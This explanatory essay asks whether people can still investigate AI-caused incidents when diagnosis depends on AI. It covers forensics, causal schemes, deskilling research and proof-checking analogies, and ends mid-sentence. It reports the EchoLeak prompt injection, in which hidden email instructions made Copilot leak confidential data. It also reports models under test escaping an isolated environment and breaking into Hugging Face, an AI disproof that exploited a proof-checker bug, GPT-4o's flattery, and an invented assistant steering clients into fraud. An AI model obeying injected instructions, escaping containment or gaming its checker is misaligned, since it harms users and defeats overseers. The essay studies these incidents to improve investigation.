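# Can people still investigate AI-caused incidents when the diagnosis depends on AI?

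## How incidents are investigated, and when the work needs AI

An AI-caused incident is an event in which the use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. A chatbot might give dangerous medical advice, or an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a browser or a payment account) might forward private mail to a stranger. Somebody has to find out what happened, why, and who is responsible. Engineers and accident investigators have traditionally done this by reading the evidence themselves. With AI systems, the evidence can be more text than a team could read, or be in a form that no person can read, and investigators have begun to use other AI systems to read part of it. Whether people can still investigate, or can only approve an AI's conclusions, depends on what an investigation involves and which parts of it need AI.

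The standard international definition of an AI incident comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm: injury to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of legal duties that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; or harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an AI hazard. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use and finds that some include near misses while others require actual harm. There is also no agreement on whether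 a failure that recurs across many deployments of one model counts as one incident or many. An investigator who treats each recurrence as a separate incident may never look for the common cause.

### The stages of an investigation

Writers on AI incidents borrow heavily from aviation. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates about 1,200 aviation accidents and incidents a year. According to NTSB's *The Investigative Process*, staff gather facts at the scene and from flight logs, maintenance records and interviews, then piece together the sequence of events. They determine a probable cause, publish a report and then press for the adoption of their recommendations. The phases overlap, and the agency tries to finish within 12 to 24 months. The rules for handling electronic evidence come from digital forensics. *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response*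 (Kent, Chevalier and colleagues, 2006), a handbook from the US standards agency NIST, calls for protecting the integrity of the data throughout and keeping a strict chain of custody, a record of who held each piece of evidence and when.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) follow an invented case through such a process in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*. A financial advisory firm uses another company's AI assistant, which can look up documents and execute transactions. Over several weeks the assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually it makes an unauthorised transaction.

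The firm has to preserve the evidence before it changes or disappears. The exact text the model was processing when it acted disappears almost at once, because it sits in working memory and operators rarely save it. Logs last longer. Training data and model files last longest, but the provider holds them and the firm cannot reach them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's rule is to first collect whatever evidence within reach will disappear soonest. Investigators also take a snapshot of the document store, which changes as the firm uses it. They compute a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone alters the contents.

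Investigators build a timeline from these materials. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for insuring AI agents, describes this as gathering the data, filling in what is missing, and reconstructing the agent's tool calls and intermediate decisions as well as the final harmful output. Ideally, the reconstruction includes the visible reasoning, which is the step-by-step text a model writes before it answers or acts. For the advisory firm, the timeline should at least show the week the steering began and whether a model update or a new document came just before it.

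Investigators then consider the possible causes. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list five, and more than one may apply: someone poisoned the data used to fine-tune the model; someone corrupted an entry in the document store; an attacker slipped instructions into text the assistant read (a prompt injection); a model update changed the assistant's behaviour; or the checks on the transaction tool were weak.

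The ways to test these candidates depend on who is investigating. The firm can replay the events without the suspect document and see whether the steering stops, but it cannot inspect the model. The provider can look for traces of poisoned training data. A regulator who sees only inputs and outputs has to probe the system from outside, or build and study a substitute model, and can be much less confident in the conclusion. All three also have to deal with the fact that a language model can respond differently to the same input. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, recommends controlling the random seed, the number that starts the model's random draws, when re-creating a failure. Even so, one replay that fails to reproduce the behaviour proves little, so it is better to run many and compare how often the behaviour appears.

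Once investigators have established a cause, they recommend changes, and someone decides who is responsible. In aviation, these two tasks are separate. *NTSB Investigation Process*, a guide from an aviation trade association, explains that NTSB proceedings have no adverse parties and are not meant to settle rights, liabilities or blame. Courts, regulators and insurers handle those questions, and if a crash turns out to be a crime, the police or the FBI lead the investigation.

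These stages involve three kinds of work. Forensics means recovering, preserving and reading the evidence of what a system did. Root-cause analysis means working back from the incident to the technical, human and organisational factors that caused it. Accountability means an identifiable person or organisation has to answer for the harm, by explaining it, paying for it or changing what they do.

Any of these tasks can fail while the others succeed. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which had its own records and full access to the model. The company could only suggest that several changes, each of which seemed beneficial, had together caused the problem. In that case the forensics could be complete and the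 root-cause analysis still inconclusive. The reverse happens when an engineer guesses the right cause and the repair works, but nobody preserved the logs, so the finding would not survive a challenge in court. A developer can also diagnose a failure correctly and keep the result to itself. The paper notes that developers have poor incentives to share such findings, and that outsiders then cannot hold them to account. And a company can compensate a victim for what its agent did even though it has deleted every record of the incident and left the fault in place.

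### Chains of causes

Accident investigators seldom look for a single cause. Estimates attribute 70 to 80 percent of aviation accidents at least partly to human error. But in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, Shappell and Wiegmann (2000) compare stopping at "pilot error" to telling patients they are sick without examining why. They developed their scheme, HFACS, from more than 300 naval aviation accidents and based it on the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens when holes in several layers of defence line up.

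HFACS has four levels, and an investigator works through them backwards from the crash. The first is unsafe acts, such as a crew fixating on a burned-out warning light and not noticing that the aircraft is descending into the ground. The second is preconditions for those acts, such as fatigue or poor communication in the cockpit. The third is unsafe supervision, as when a manager pairs two inexperienced pilots and sends them at night into known bad weather. The fourth is organisational influences, such as a budget cut that reduced training and flying hours and left the manager with nobody better to send. Shappell and Wiegmann call the crew's acts active failures and the rest latent failures, which can go unnoticed for weeks or longer. Even careful investigators may miss latent failures because they are so far removed from the crash.

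Ezell and colleagues adapt this way of thinking to AI agents and sort causes into three kinds:

- System factors belong to the agent wherever anyone uses it: training data, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the scaffolding, which is the ordinary code that passes inputs and outputs between the model, the user and the tools.
- Contextual factors belong to the particular occasion, such as an ambiguous task, a faulty tool or a web page with malicious text.
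- Cognitive errors are visible breakdowns in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. The label does not imply a human-like mind; it describes where in the task the behaviour went wrong.

They apply the scheme to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a user's mail and files. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would give up confidential data without the user clicking on anything. The system factor was scaffolding that neither filtered out the malicious input nor stopped the confidential output. The contextual factor was the email itself, sitting in an inbox that Copilot could read. On the cognitive error the public evidence gives out. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's own requests, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. These are different faults and might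 need different repairs. To tell them apart, investigators would need the activity logs, the model's reasoning and the history of changes to Copilot's defences, none of which the public advisories contained. (Researchers found the flaw and Microsoft fixed it, so on the OECD's terms it was a hazard unless somebody had already used it to do harm.)

A model's written reasoning would be of limited help, because it does not always match the process that produced the model's action. The scheme also covers management in less detail than HFACS does. An aviation investigator would also ask who approved an assistant that handled strangers' mail and confidential files together, what testing they required, and whether anyone had raised the risk. Investigators can answer those questions from interviews and company documents, which people can read themselves.

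### Why an investigation may need AI

The most obvious reason investigations need AI is the volume of records. Even before an investigation begins, the OECD's incident monitor relies on language models to find AI incidents in the news. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, these models classify about 1,000 AI-related events a day, drawn from a service that processes more than 150,000 articles. Sidhu and colleagues write that automated monitors inside AI companies catch signals that people could not feasibly find by hand at that scale. Human reports still accounted for 38.3 percent of incidents in a study of generative AI cloud services that their paper cites. A single incident can also produce a huge number of records when many agents act at once. This happened in July 2026, when models under test at OpenAI got out of an isolated environment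 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Speed is a separate problem, because even a short log can describe events that ended before anyone looked. During an incident, someone has to decide what to shut down and which evidence to save. The provider may also update the model, leaving outsiders unable to test the version involved. Under the EU AI Act, a provider may have as little as two days to notify the authorities, although the final account of causes can come later.

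Incidents are harder to investigate when no person has read the code. Suppose a coding agent adds payments to an online shop and, as in an example from Ezell and colleagues, builds its own form for card details instead of using a safer ready-made one. The shop's staff accept the code without reading it, and card numbers leak. In an ordinary software failure, the investigator can interview the programmer, but here no programmer remembers the choice, so the investigator must work out the design from the code alone. A skilled person can do that for one form, but for a large system that agents have rewritten many times, it may take longer than anyone is willing to wait.

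The hardest behaviour to investigate is the kind that comes from the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, as GPT-4o's flattery did. Nobody can read weights the way they read code, so investigators work indirectly, by comparing the weights before and after an update, tracing which training examples influenced an output, or measuring activity inside the model as it runs. Much of this is ordinary computation that a trained person can follow step by step. If AI is needed, it is for searching through the results and proposing what they mean, and it is quite possible that AI will fail at this too.

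### Degrees of dependence

In the mildest case, AI is a convenience. Two investigators could read a few hundred log entries in an afternoon, and an analysis agent (an AI agent that reads evidence and reports on it for investigators) saves them that time. If the agent breaks down, the investigation takes longer.

In other cases, people could do the work but not soon enough. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for six hours a day covers 90,000 words. One person would need about 1,100 working days just to read 100 million words of logs, without comparing any entries, and a team of twenty would need about eleven weeks. An NTSB investigation has time for that, but a company that has to decide this week whether to switch a system back on does not. AI may therefore be necessary for one investigator and only convenient for another with the same logs. A regulator can remove the need for AI in such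 cases by allowing more time or hiring more staff.

A diagnosis is AI-dependent when people could not reach it in the time available without AI tools. In the extreme case, they could not reach it however long they had, which may be true for some behaviour that comes from a model's weights. Using AI only for convenience does not make a diagnosis AI-dependent, but investigators who do so habitually could become dependent if they stop practising without it.

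### What people still need to be able to do

"Human capability" in an investigation covers at least three capacities, and a person or an agency can lose one and keep another.

One capacity is diagnosing an incident without AI, by working from the raw evidence to the cause. No one can do this when the work is beyond any person, so the investigation then depends entirely on the other two capacities.

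Another task is checking an AI's diagnosis. If an analysis agent blames the advisory firm's trouble on a corrupted document, a checker can open the log entries the agent cites, confirm that they exist, remove the document and run the assistant again. That can take much less skill than finding the document. Noticing that the agent never considered poisoned training data takes more skill, and a checker who asks only whether the report sounds plausible will miss it. Automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's answer without enough checking, makes such omissions easier to miss.

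The last is commissioning a second, independent diagnosis. A regulator whose staff can't read the logs can still hire someone who can, if it has the money and the legal power to obtain the evidence. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) provided an account of the July 2026 break-in alongside OpenAI's own technical report. It was written by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from another research group. Whoever commissions the diagnosis still needs to understand enough to see where two accounts conflict and what evidence would settle the disagreement, and Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators may lack that expertise. Agreement between two accounts is weaker evidence if both investigators relied on the same AI model or on logs the developer had selected, because a single error could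 have produced both answers.

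## Why relying on AI diagnosis might or might not weaken investigations

The worry that automation makes the people who supervise it less capable is much older than AI agents. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial plants that mostly ran themselves while a human operator stood by for trouble. People who think AI will weaken incident investigation are largely applying Bainbridge's argument to a new job. The opposing argument is that investigators differ from plant operators because they can often test an answer they couldn't have found themselves.

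### How automation can erode diagnostic skill

A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much of their work as possible. Operators are left with the tasks the designer could not automate, including taking over when something abnormal happens, which takes more skill than normal operation. But people remember best what they use often, and Bainbridge argues that working knowledge of a plant develops only through use and feedback. An operator who has spent years watching a screen may therefore no longer have the skill to take over when the automatic controls fail.

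Something similar could happen to an engineer who investigates AI-caused incidents. Suppose a company has 42 incidents a month, and an analysis agent explains 40 of them and passes two to the engineer. Before the agent, the engineer worked through all 42 and learned from the easy ones what an ordinary log looks like and which alarms don't indicate a problem. Now the engineer sees only the two strangest cases and starts on them without that background. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive up to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing.

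People also struggle to check automation. Vigilance experiments have found that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. People also stop monitoring automation effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If management installed the computer because it made better decisions than the operator, it is hard to see on what grounds the operator should overrule it, and Bainbridge called checking its decisions an impossible task.

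When a machine takes over work, people can lose the skill of doing it, which is called deskilling, and newcomers may never learn it. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants depended on skills their operators had gained from manual work, which later generations could not be expected to have. In incident work, juniors learn on the routine cases that an agent handles most easily. A company might not notice the problem for ten years because its senior people can still take over, and when they retire there may be nobody left to teach the skill.

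Bainbridge thought decline could be avoided. Operators could run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or practise on a simulator, although unanticipated faults cannot be simulated. Designers could make the computer decide by methods and at a speed that a person can follow, even if that made it somewhat less efficient. The most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. By this argument, decline is likely mainly where nobody pays for practice. The argument also concerns people with seconds or minutes to act. Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure, and an NTSB team is closer to that condition than an engineer in the middle of an incident.

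With AI, the tool for diagnosing a fault may have the same fault, a difficulty that plant operators seldom faced. If a model mistook a hidden instruction for a user's request, a second copy of that model may make the same mistake when it reads the log. Suppose two investigators are each wrong in 10 percent of cases. Both will be wrong in only 1 percent of cases if their errors are independent, but in 10 percent if they fail on exactly the same cases, so that the second opinion adds nothing. Two different AI models will probably fall in between.

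### Who takes the blame

A weak investigation can also blame the wrong party. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the title term for a person who had limited control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they put the aircraft into a stall from which they never recovered. The French investigators listed several causes, including the feedback from the aircraft's systems and the crew's training and responses, but American news coverage concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up on this model and had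 begun replacing them, but this aircraft still had the old ones. The certification rules also direct attention to the pilot. Under them, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so a problem with the handover itself can only count as the pilot's failure.

Elish also describes a contrasting case, in which blame reached the manufacturer. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. The technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain. The accidents became public about two years after the first overdose, and by then months of inquiry had traced the fault to the software. This suggests that competent investigators can protect operators from blame if they find the cause before the accidents become public.

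An investigator could also become a crumple zone, though Elish does not discuss this. Suppose a company promises that a person reviews every AI diagnosis, but gives the reviewer twenty minutes to check a report based on a million log entries. If the diagnosis is wrong, the reviewer could be blamed for signing it. Elish's evidence comes from a few famous accidents and mostly concerns press coverage and public perception, so it shows that blame can shift in this way but not how often it does.

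### Finding a cause and checking it

Much of the case for decline is weaker if checking a diagnosis is easy. An incident from July 2026 illustrates how easy it can be. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, accepted the disproof, but it was wrong and had exploited a bug in Lean. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Kiran Gopinathan reduced it three days later to a small file in which Lean accepted a plain contradiction. De Moura, who created Lean, and his colleagues pushed a fix one hour after the report.

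Finding the flaw took expertise, but anyone with Lean could run the small file and confirm that Lean accepted the contradiction. The result would have been just as convincing if an AI had found the flaw. Some AI-caused incidents allow the same kind of test. With EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw, a tester can send the malicious email to an isolated copy of the assistant, see whether confidential data come out, and try again after the repair. For the financial advisory firm, whose assistant steered clients towards a fraudulent product, a tester can compare how often the steering occurs with and without the suspect document. It might occur in 30 runs out of 100 with the document and in 2 out of 100 without it. A reviewer can confirm those numbers without trusting the agent that suggested the document.

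In *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'* (Salter, 2026), two specialists in software incidents, John Allspaw and Beth Adele Long, answer engineers' questions about using AI. Long finds it much harder to evaluate an AI's "wall of text" during an incident than a colleague's brief remark, because people know which colleagues tend to be right. Allspaw asks what data the AI dismissed as unimportant when it built a timeline of the incident. An investigator should therefore ask an analysis agent for a short test that could prove its diagnosis wrong, and be more suspicious of a long, plausible narrative.

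Accident investigators have always relied on specialists whose work they could not do themselves. A former pilot on the team, for example, takes a metallurgist's word about a cracked bolt. Dekker, Cilliers and Hofmeyr (2011), in *The complexity of failure*, point out that no single person can in practice understand a whole jet airliner, although it is understandable in principle. Relying on an AI continues this dependence, but a metallurgist, unlike an AI, has a professional record and can face questions in court.

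Unaided investigators also make systematic mistakes. Dekker and colleagues cite an analysis of US aviation accidents from 1999 to 2006, in which investigators attributed 96 percent largely to the flight crew and gave people as the sole cause in 81 percent. If so many of those investigations looked no further than the crew, AI has a lower standard to meet than people who argue that it weakens investigations tend to assume. However, an AI that learned from such reports might make the same mistake.

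### Doubts about the single root cause

Some safety researchers doubt that complex accidents have a root cause. Richard Cook argues in *How Complex Systems Fail* that attributing an accident to one is fundamentally wrong, because an overt failure requires several faults together. Allspaw applied this to software outages in *Each necessary, but only jointly sufficient*, a 2012 post on the personal blog Kitchen Soap. The title means that removing any one of the causes would have prevented the accident, but none of them could have produced it alone. Allspaw thinks organisations still want a single cause because it is easy to explain and gives them one thing to fix, and sometimes one person to punish.

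Dekker and colleagues trace the habit to a Newtonian view of the world, in which every effect has an identifiable cause and every accident has one true story for investigators to uncover. They recall that investigators of the 1996 crash of a TWA jumbo jet off New York looked for a "eureka part", a broken component that would explain everything, and never found it.

A reader of Allspaw's essay objected that the Air France crash did have a root cause, because pilots can recover from a stall at that height by lowering the nose and these pilots raised it. Allspaw answered that they climbed for a reason, and that preventing similar accidents depends on learning that reason. The health and safety expert Vincent Theobald-Vega has defended root-cause analysis by arguing that it gives bad results when people do it badly. Surfing Complexity's *Not causal chains, but interactions and adaptations* (2025)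 replies that even a good official guide to the method rests on a wrong model of how complex systems fail. Cooper (2024), in *Rule-6 tames complexity*, disputes the idea that accidents simply emerge from complexity and that nobody can predict or prevent them.

Investigators can accept much of this and still investigate, because root-cause analysis, despite its name, does not require a single answer. The doubts weaken the idea that AI will take away people's ability to find the true cause, since on this view people never had that ability. But they also weaken the argument that AI diagnoses are easy to check. If an accident needed five conditions, removing any one of them will stop it from recurring in a test. The test therefore shows that a condition mattered, but not which others did. An AI that names only the corrupted document would pass, and so would one that names only the weak check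 on transactions.

### The comparison with machine-checked proof

Mathematics now has a more extreme version of the same situation, in which AI produces results that no person could read in full but that people have good reason to trust. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a computer checks every step of a formal proof down to the basic rules of logic. People used to write such proofs by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In 2026, Anthropic's AI wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

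On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line, AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it the next day. Volunteers had established that the formal statement is the right one, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accept the proof. One of these checkers, con-leche, went through all 1,468,418 declarations in 3 minutes and 15 seconds (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Lean relies on a "small trusted component", the kernel, which has to approve every proof (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*), so people can concentrate on checking the kernel and use it to check the 17 million lines.

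So people can rely on a finding that they could not have produced and have not read. But the checker must not share the errors of whatever it checks. The false Collatz disproof got past two checkers because of unrelated bugs, one in Lean's kernel and the other in an out-of-date copy of nanoda, a checker written separately in another programming language. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its author had carried over that part of the design. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) was sceptical of independent checkers after this episode, because its author knew of no case in which one had caught such an error after a kernel missed it. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI specialised in cybersecurity had found more mistakes in the kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. That is better evidence for independent checkers, although it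 comes from a deliberate search for bugs and not from a false proof that somebody had believed.

Claude wrote both the Riemann proof and, under Breitner's close supervision, con-leche, a program that checked it. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that con-leche comes with a proof that its method is consistent, and that Lean's official kernel checked that consistency proof. Nanoda, a checker written by Chris Bailey, also accepted the Riemann proof. An incident investigator who uses one AI model to check another has no comparable protection against circularity.

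A checker also certifies only the statement it receives. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. When OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 290 came with Lean code, and in around 38 of those the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) adds that an AI translating a written proof into Lean can change its meaning until Lean accepts it. The formal proof is then valid, but it is no evidence for the written argument. Most of this difficulty does not apply to the Riemann hypothesis, because its formal statement takes only a few lines and experts had vetted it beforehand.

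Incident findings can rarely be stated neatly, and only some come with a test that doesn't depend on trusting the AI.

| Finding | Available check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has altered this log since collection | Compute the file's hash again and compare | Whether the log was complete to begin with |
| A malicious email can make the assistant leak data | Send it to an isolated copy of the same version | Whether the actual leak happened this way |
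| A corrupted document contributed to the steering | Run the assistant many times with and without it | Which other conditions were necessary |
| A training change made the model flattering | Retrain without the change, if the developer will pay for it | Whether several changes acted together |
| A manager knowingly ignored a warning | Compare emails, interviews and meeting notes | What the manager understood at the time |
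| Budget cuts weakened safety testing | Compare periods or companies, and judge | Whether better-funded testing would have caught the fault |

Findings about people and organisations are harder to test by rerunning events than findings about machines. Dekker and colleagues describe a Singapore Airlines crash at Taipei, where the crew tried to take off from a closed runway. A burnt-out taxiway light was part of the explanation, and a simulator could test how much difference it made. Dekker and colleagues also point out that Taiwan's exclusion from the United Nations left its airports outside the international rules on lighting and signs. Nobody can rerun the history of Taiwan and China to see whether the light would have worked if Taiwan had been included. To establish motives and organisational causes, investigators have to compare testimony, documents and similar cases, and argue about what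 they mean. An AI can help gather that material, but the conclusion can't be checked mechanically.

Even a perfect certificate does not explain the result it certifies. The Lean and Mathlib communities, for example, look forward to work that will explain the new ideas in the Riemann proof. A company can switch a repaired system back on without an explanation of the failure, but a court will need one to decide whether the company should have foreseen it.

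### How many wrong diagnoses get through

Simple arithmetic brings the two cases together. Let p be the probability that the AI's diagnosis is right, and d the probability that a human reviewer catches a wrong one. If reviewers never reject a correct diagnosis, the share of all incidents that end with an accepted wrong diagnosis is

(1 − p)(1 − d).

The following numbers are illustrative. If the AI is right in 90 percent of cases (p = 0.9) and reviewers catch 60 percent of its errors (d = 0.6), 4 percent of incidents end with a wrong diagnosis. If reviewers lose skill or stop paying attention and d falls to 0.2, that rate doubles to 8 percent. If the AI then improves to p = 0.95, the rate returns to 4 percent. With an AI that is right 96 percent of the time, the rate would be 4 percent even if reviewers caught no errors.

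This is a strong point for the optimists, because accuracy can make up for any loss of skill. The total also has to be compared with how often people would be wrong without AI. If that were 20 percent of cases, even the 8 percent would be an improvement. However, p and d may not be independent. Bainbridge's remark about automation that has long worked well suggests that d may fall because p has risen, which would cancel some of the gain. If the same AI model is used to check itself, d could be close to zero for exactly the errors that matter. Using p also assumes that a diagnosis is either right or wrong, but an AI that finds two of five contributing conditions is partly right.

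The overall error rate can also stay the same while more of the errors fall on grave incidents. For example, 50 of 1,000 incidents might be grave. In the original situation (p = 0.9, d = 0.6), with errors spread evenly, the AI gets 100 wrong, 5 of them grave, and reviewers miss 40 errors, 2 of them grave. With the better AI and weaker reviewers (p = 0.95, d = 0.2), the AI gets 50 wrong, but 30 of those could be grave. Reviewers would again miss 40 errors, 24 of them grave. The overall rate would still be 4 percent, but twelve times as many grave incidents would have an accepted wrong diagnosis.

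Errors could plausibly cluster in the most serious incidents. Elish observes that most accidents are edge cases, which combine circumstances that the designers could not anticipate. An AI that learned from past incidents may do worst on those with the fewest precedents. An attacker may also have worked harder to hide the cause of a serious incident. A better measure would therefore weight each incident i by its severity, sᵢ, and add up sᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(1 − dᵢ), where pᵢ is the accuracy of the diagnosis and dᵢ is the chance of catching an error, both estimated separately for each kind of incident.

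An organisation can respond by assigning its best reviewers to the grave incidents. If they caught 80 percent of the errors there, 6 grave errors would get through instead of 24, which is still three times as many as at the start. To catch that many, they would need skills that people have usually built up on ordinary incidents, which the organisation has handed to the AI.

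## Experiments on diagnostic skill under automation

Experimenters can test Bainbridge's argument by taking the machine away and measuring what people can still do. They can also leave the machine in place, make some of its answers wrong, and measure the share of wrong answers that people catch. That share is an estimate of d, the chance that a reviewer catches a wrong diagnosis. Most of the experiments involve pilots, programmers, students or doctors, and only a few involve professional investigators.

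### Pilots without their automation

Airline pilots learn to fly by hand, then spend most of their careers supervising machines that fly for them. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines in a simulator. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, 73 percent of that time in aircraft with a flight management computer, which calculates and follows the route.

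The 16 pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, though only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows which way to move the controls) switched off. When the pilots flew an arrival with both off, they strayed more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude in 5 of 48 cases, compared with 1 of 48 on autopilot, and left the assigned course once. Casner and colleagues describe this as a degree of rustiness.

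The thinking skills held up much less well. Without the flight management computer, six of the 16 pilots flew the wrong heading after abandoning a landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one completed the exercise without a significant error. Nearly all could still tune and follow the older radio beacons, so they remembered the procedures. They made errors because they did not keep checking where they were and what had to happen next.

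The researchers also tested whether pilots could diagnose a fault. They secretly disabled the system that warns crews of instrument failures, then made an altimeter lag, skewed a heading indicator and blocked the sensors that measure airspeed.

| What the pilots did | Altimeter | Heading indicator | Airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Checked other instruments | 69% | 63% | 94% |
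| Diagnosed the problem | 81% | 56% | 94% |
| Left the assigned altitude or heading, or came close to a stall | 75% | 38% | 94% |

Almost all of the 16 pilots noticed that something was wrong, but seven never diagnosed the heading fault, even though the cockpit had other working heading indicators. All five pilots who failed to check the other altimeters left their assigned altitude. Nearly all the pilots diagnosed the airspeed fault, which resembles the one that began the Air France 447 accident, but half of them set off the stall warning four or more times before they resolved the problem.

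Pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better, possibly because the training covers only a few familiar failures. Attention seemed to matter more. Every two minutes or so, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight, and those whose minds wandered more set off more stall warnings (a correlation of 0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing, although less able pilots may simply let their minds wander more.

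The experiment has no baseline. The researchers had not tested these pilots earlier in their careers or compared them with pilots of less automated aircraft, so some of the 16 may never have been good at diagnosing false readings. In a 1971 experiment that did have a baseline, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. Their handling of the controls had held up surprisingly well, but their memory for procedures and other thinking skills had deteriorated significantly. However, those people had stopped flying altogether, whereas airline pilots still watch the automation at work.

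### Newcomers who learn with AI

The pilots had learned to fly by hand before machines took over. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied whether people using AI fail to learn a skill in the first place. The study recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made Python code for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio and could use written instructions and web search. A randomly chosen half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

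The AI users averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the others 67 percent, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The difference was about three quarters of a standard deviation (d = 0.738, p = 0.010, where d is the standard effect size, not the reviewer's d). It was 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than the 17 implied by the summary's averages. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

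The gap was largest on the debugging questions, which tested whether people could find and diagnose errors in code, and smallest on the questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison and call it exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result. They attribute the gap to people without AI getting more practice with errors. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, and the median AI user ran into one. More of the errors in the group without AI also came from misunderstanding Trio, and people had to understand how the library worked to fix them. This is the mechanism Bainbridge described, occurring within a single hour, because people using the assistant encountered fewer of the errors from which they would have learned to diagnose.

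The scores also varied with how people used the AI. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write all the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 |
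| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |

The 12 people who asked the AI for explanations or concepts averaged 69 percent, about the same as the programmers without AI. The other 12 averaged 33 percent. These habits were not randomly assigned, so the difference doesn't show that AI is harmless to people who ask it the right questions. People who ask about concepts may already be better programmers, or more curious. Likewise, the four people who kept handing their errors to the AI had the lowest scores and took the longest, but they may have asked for so much help because they were already struggling.

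In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke accepts as obvious that people learn less from a task they hand to AI, but argues that they may still learn more overall if they complete more tasks. Someone who learns 75 percent as much from each task would have to do a third more tasks to learn the same amount. The AI users in this experiment were not measurably faster, but Goedecke points out that many of them retyped the AI's code by hand, which slowed them down without improving their scores. His argument may work for ordinary programming, but it works less well for serious incidents, because a company has a limited number of them, however quickly its engineers work.

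Goedecke also objects that GPT-4o was already an old model. But it could write complete, correct solutions to both tasks, so a better model is unlikely to have left people more to work out themselves. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents that do the whole job.

### Mixed results from other learning experiments

Losses also appear in simpler tasks. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems and let some participants use AI on the first 12. Nobody had help on the last three, and the people who had used AI solved fewer of them and skipped more. Some of the gap may be an artefact, because people in the AI group could have let the AI answer the screening questions meant to exclude anyone who could not do basic fractions. The extra skipping is a concern for investigators, who often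 have to keep looking after their first few explanations fail.

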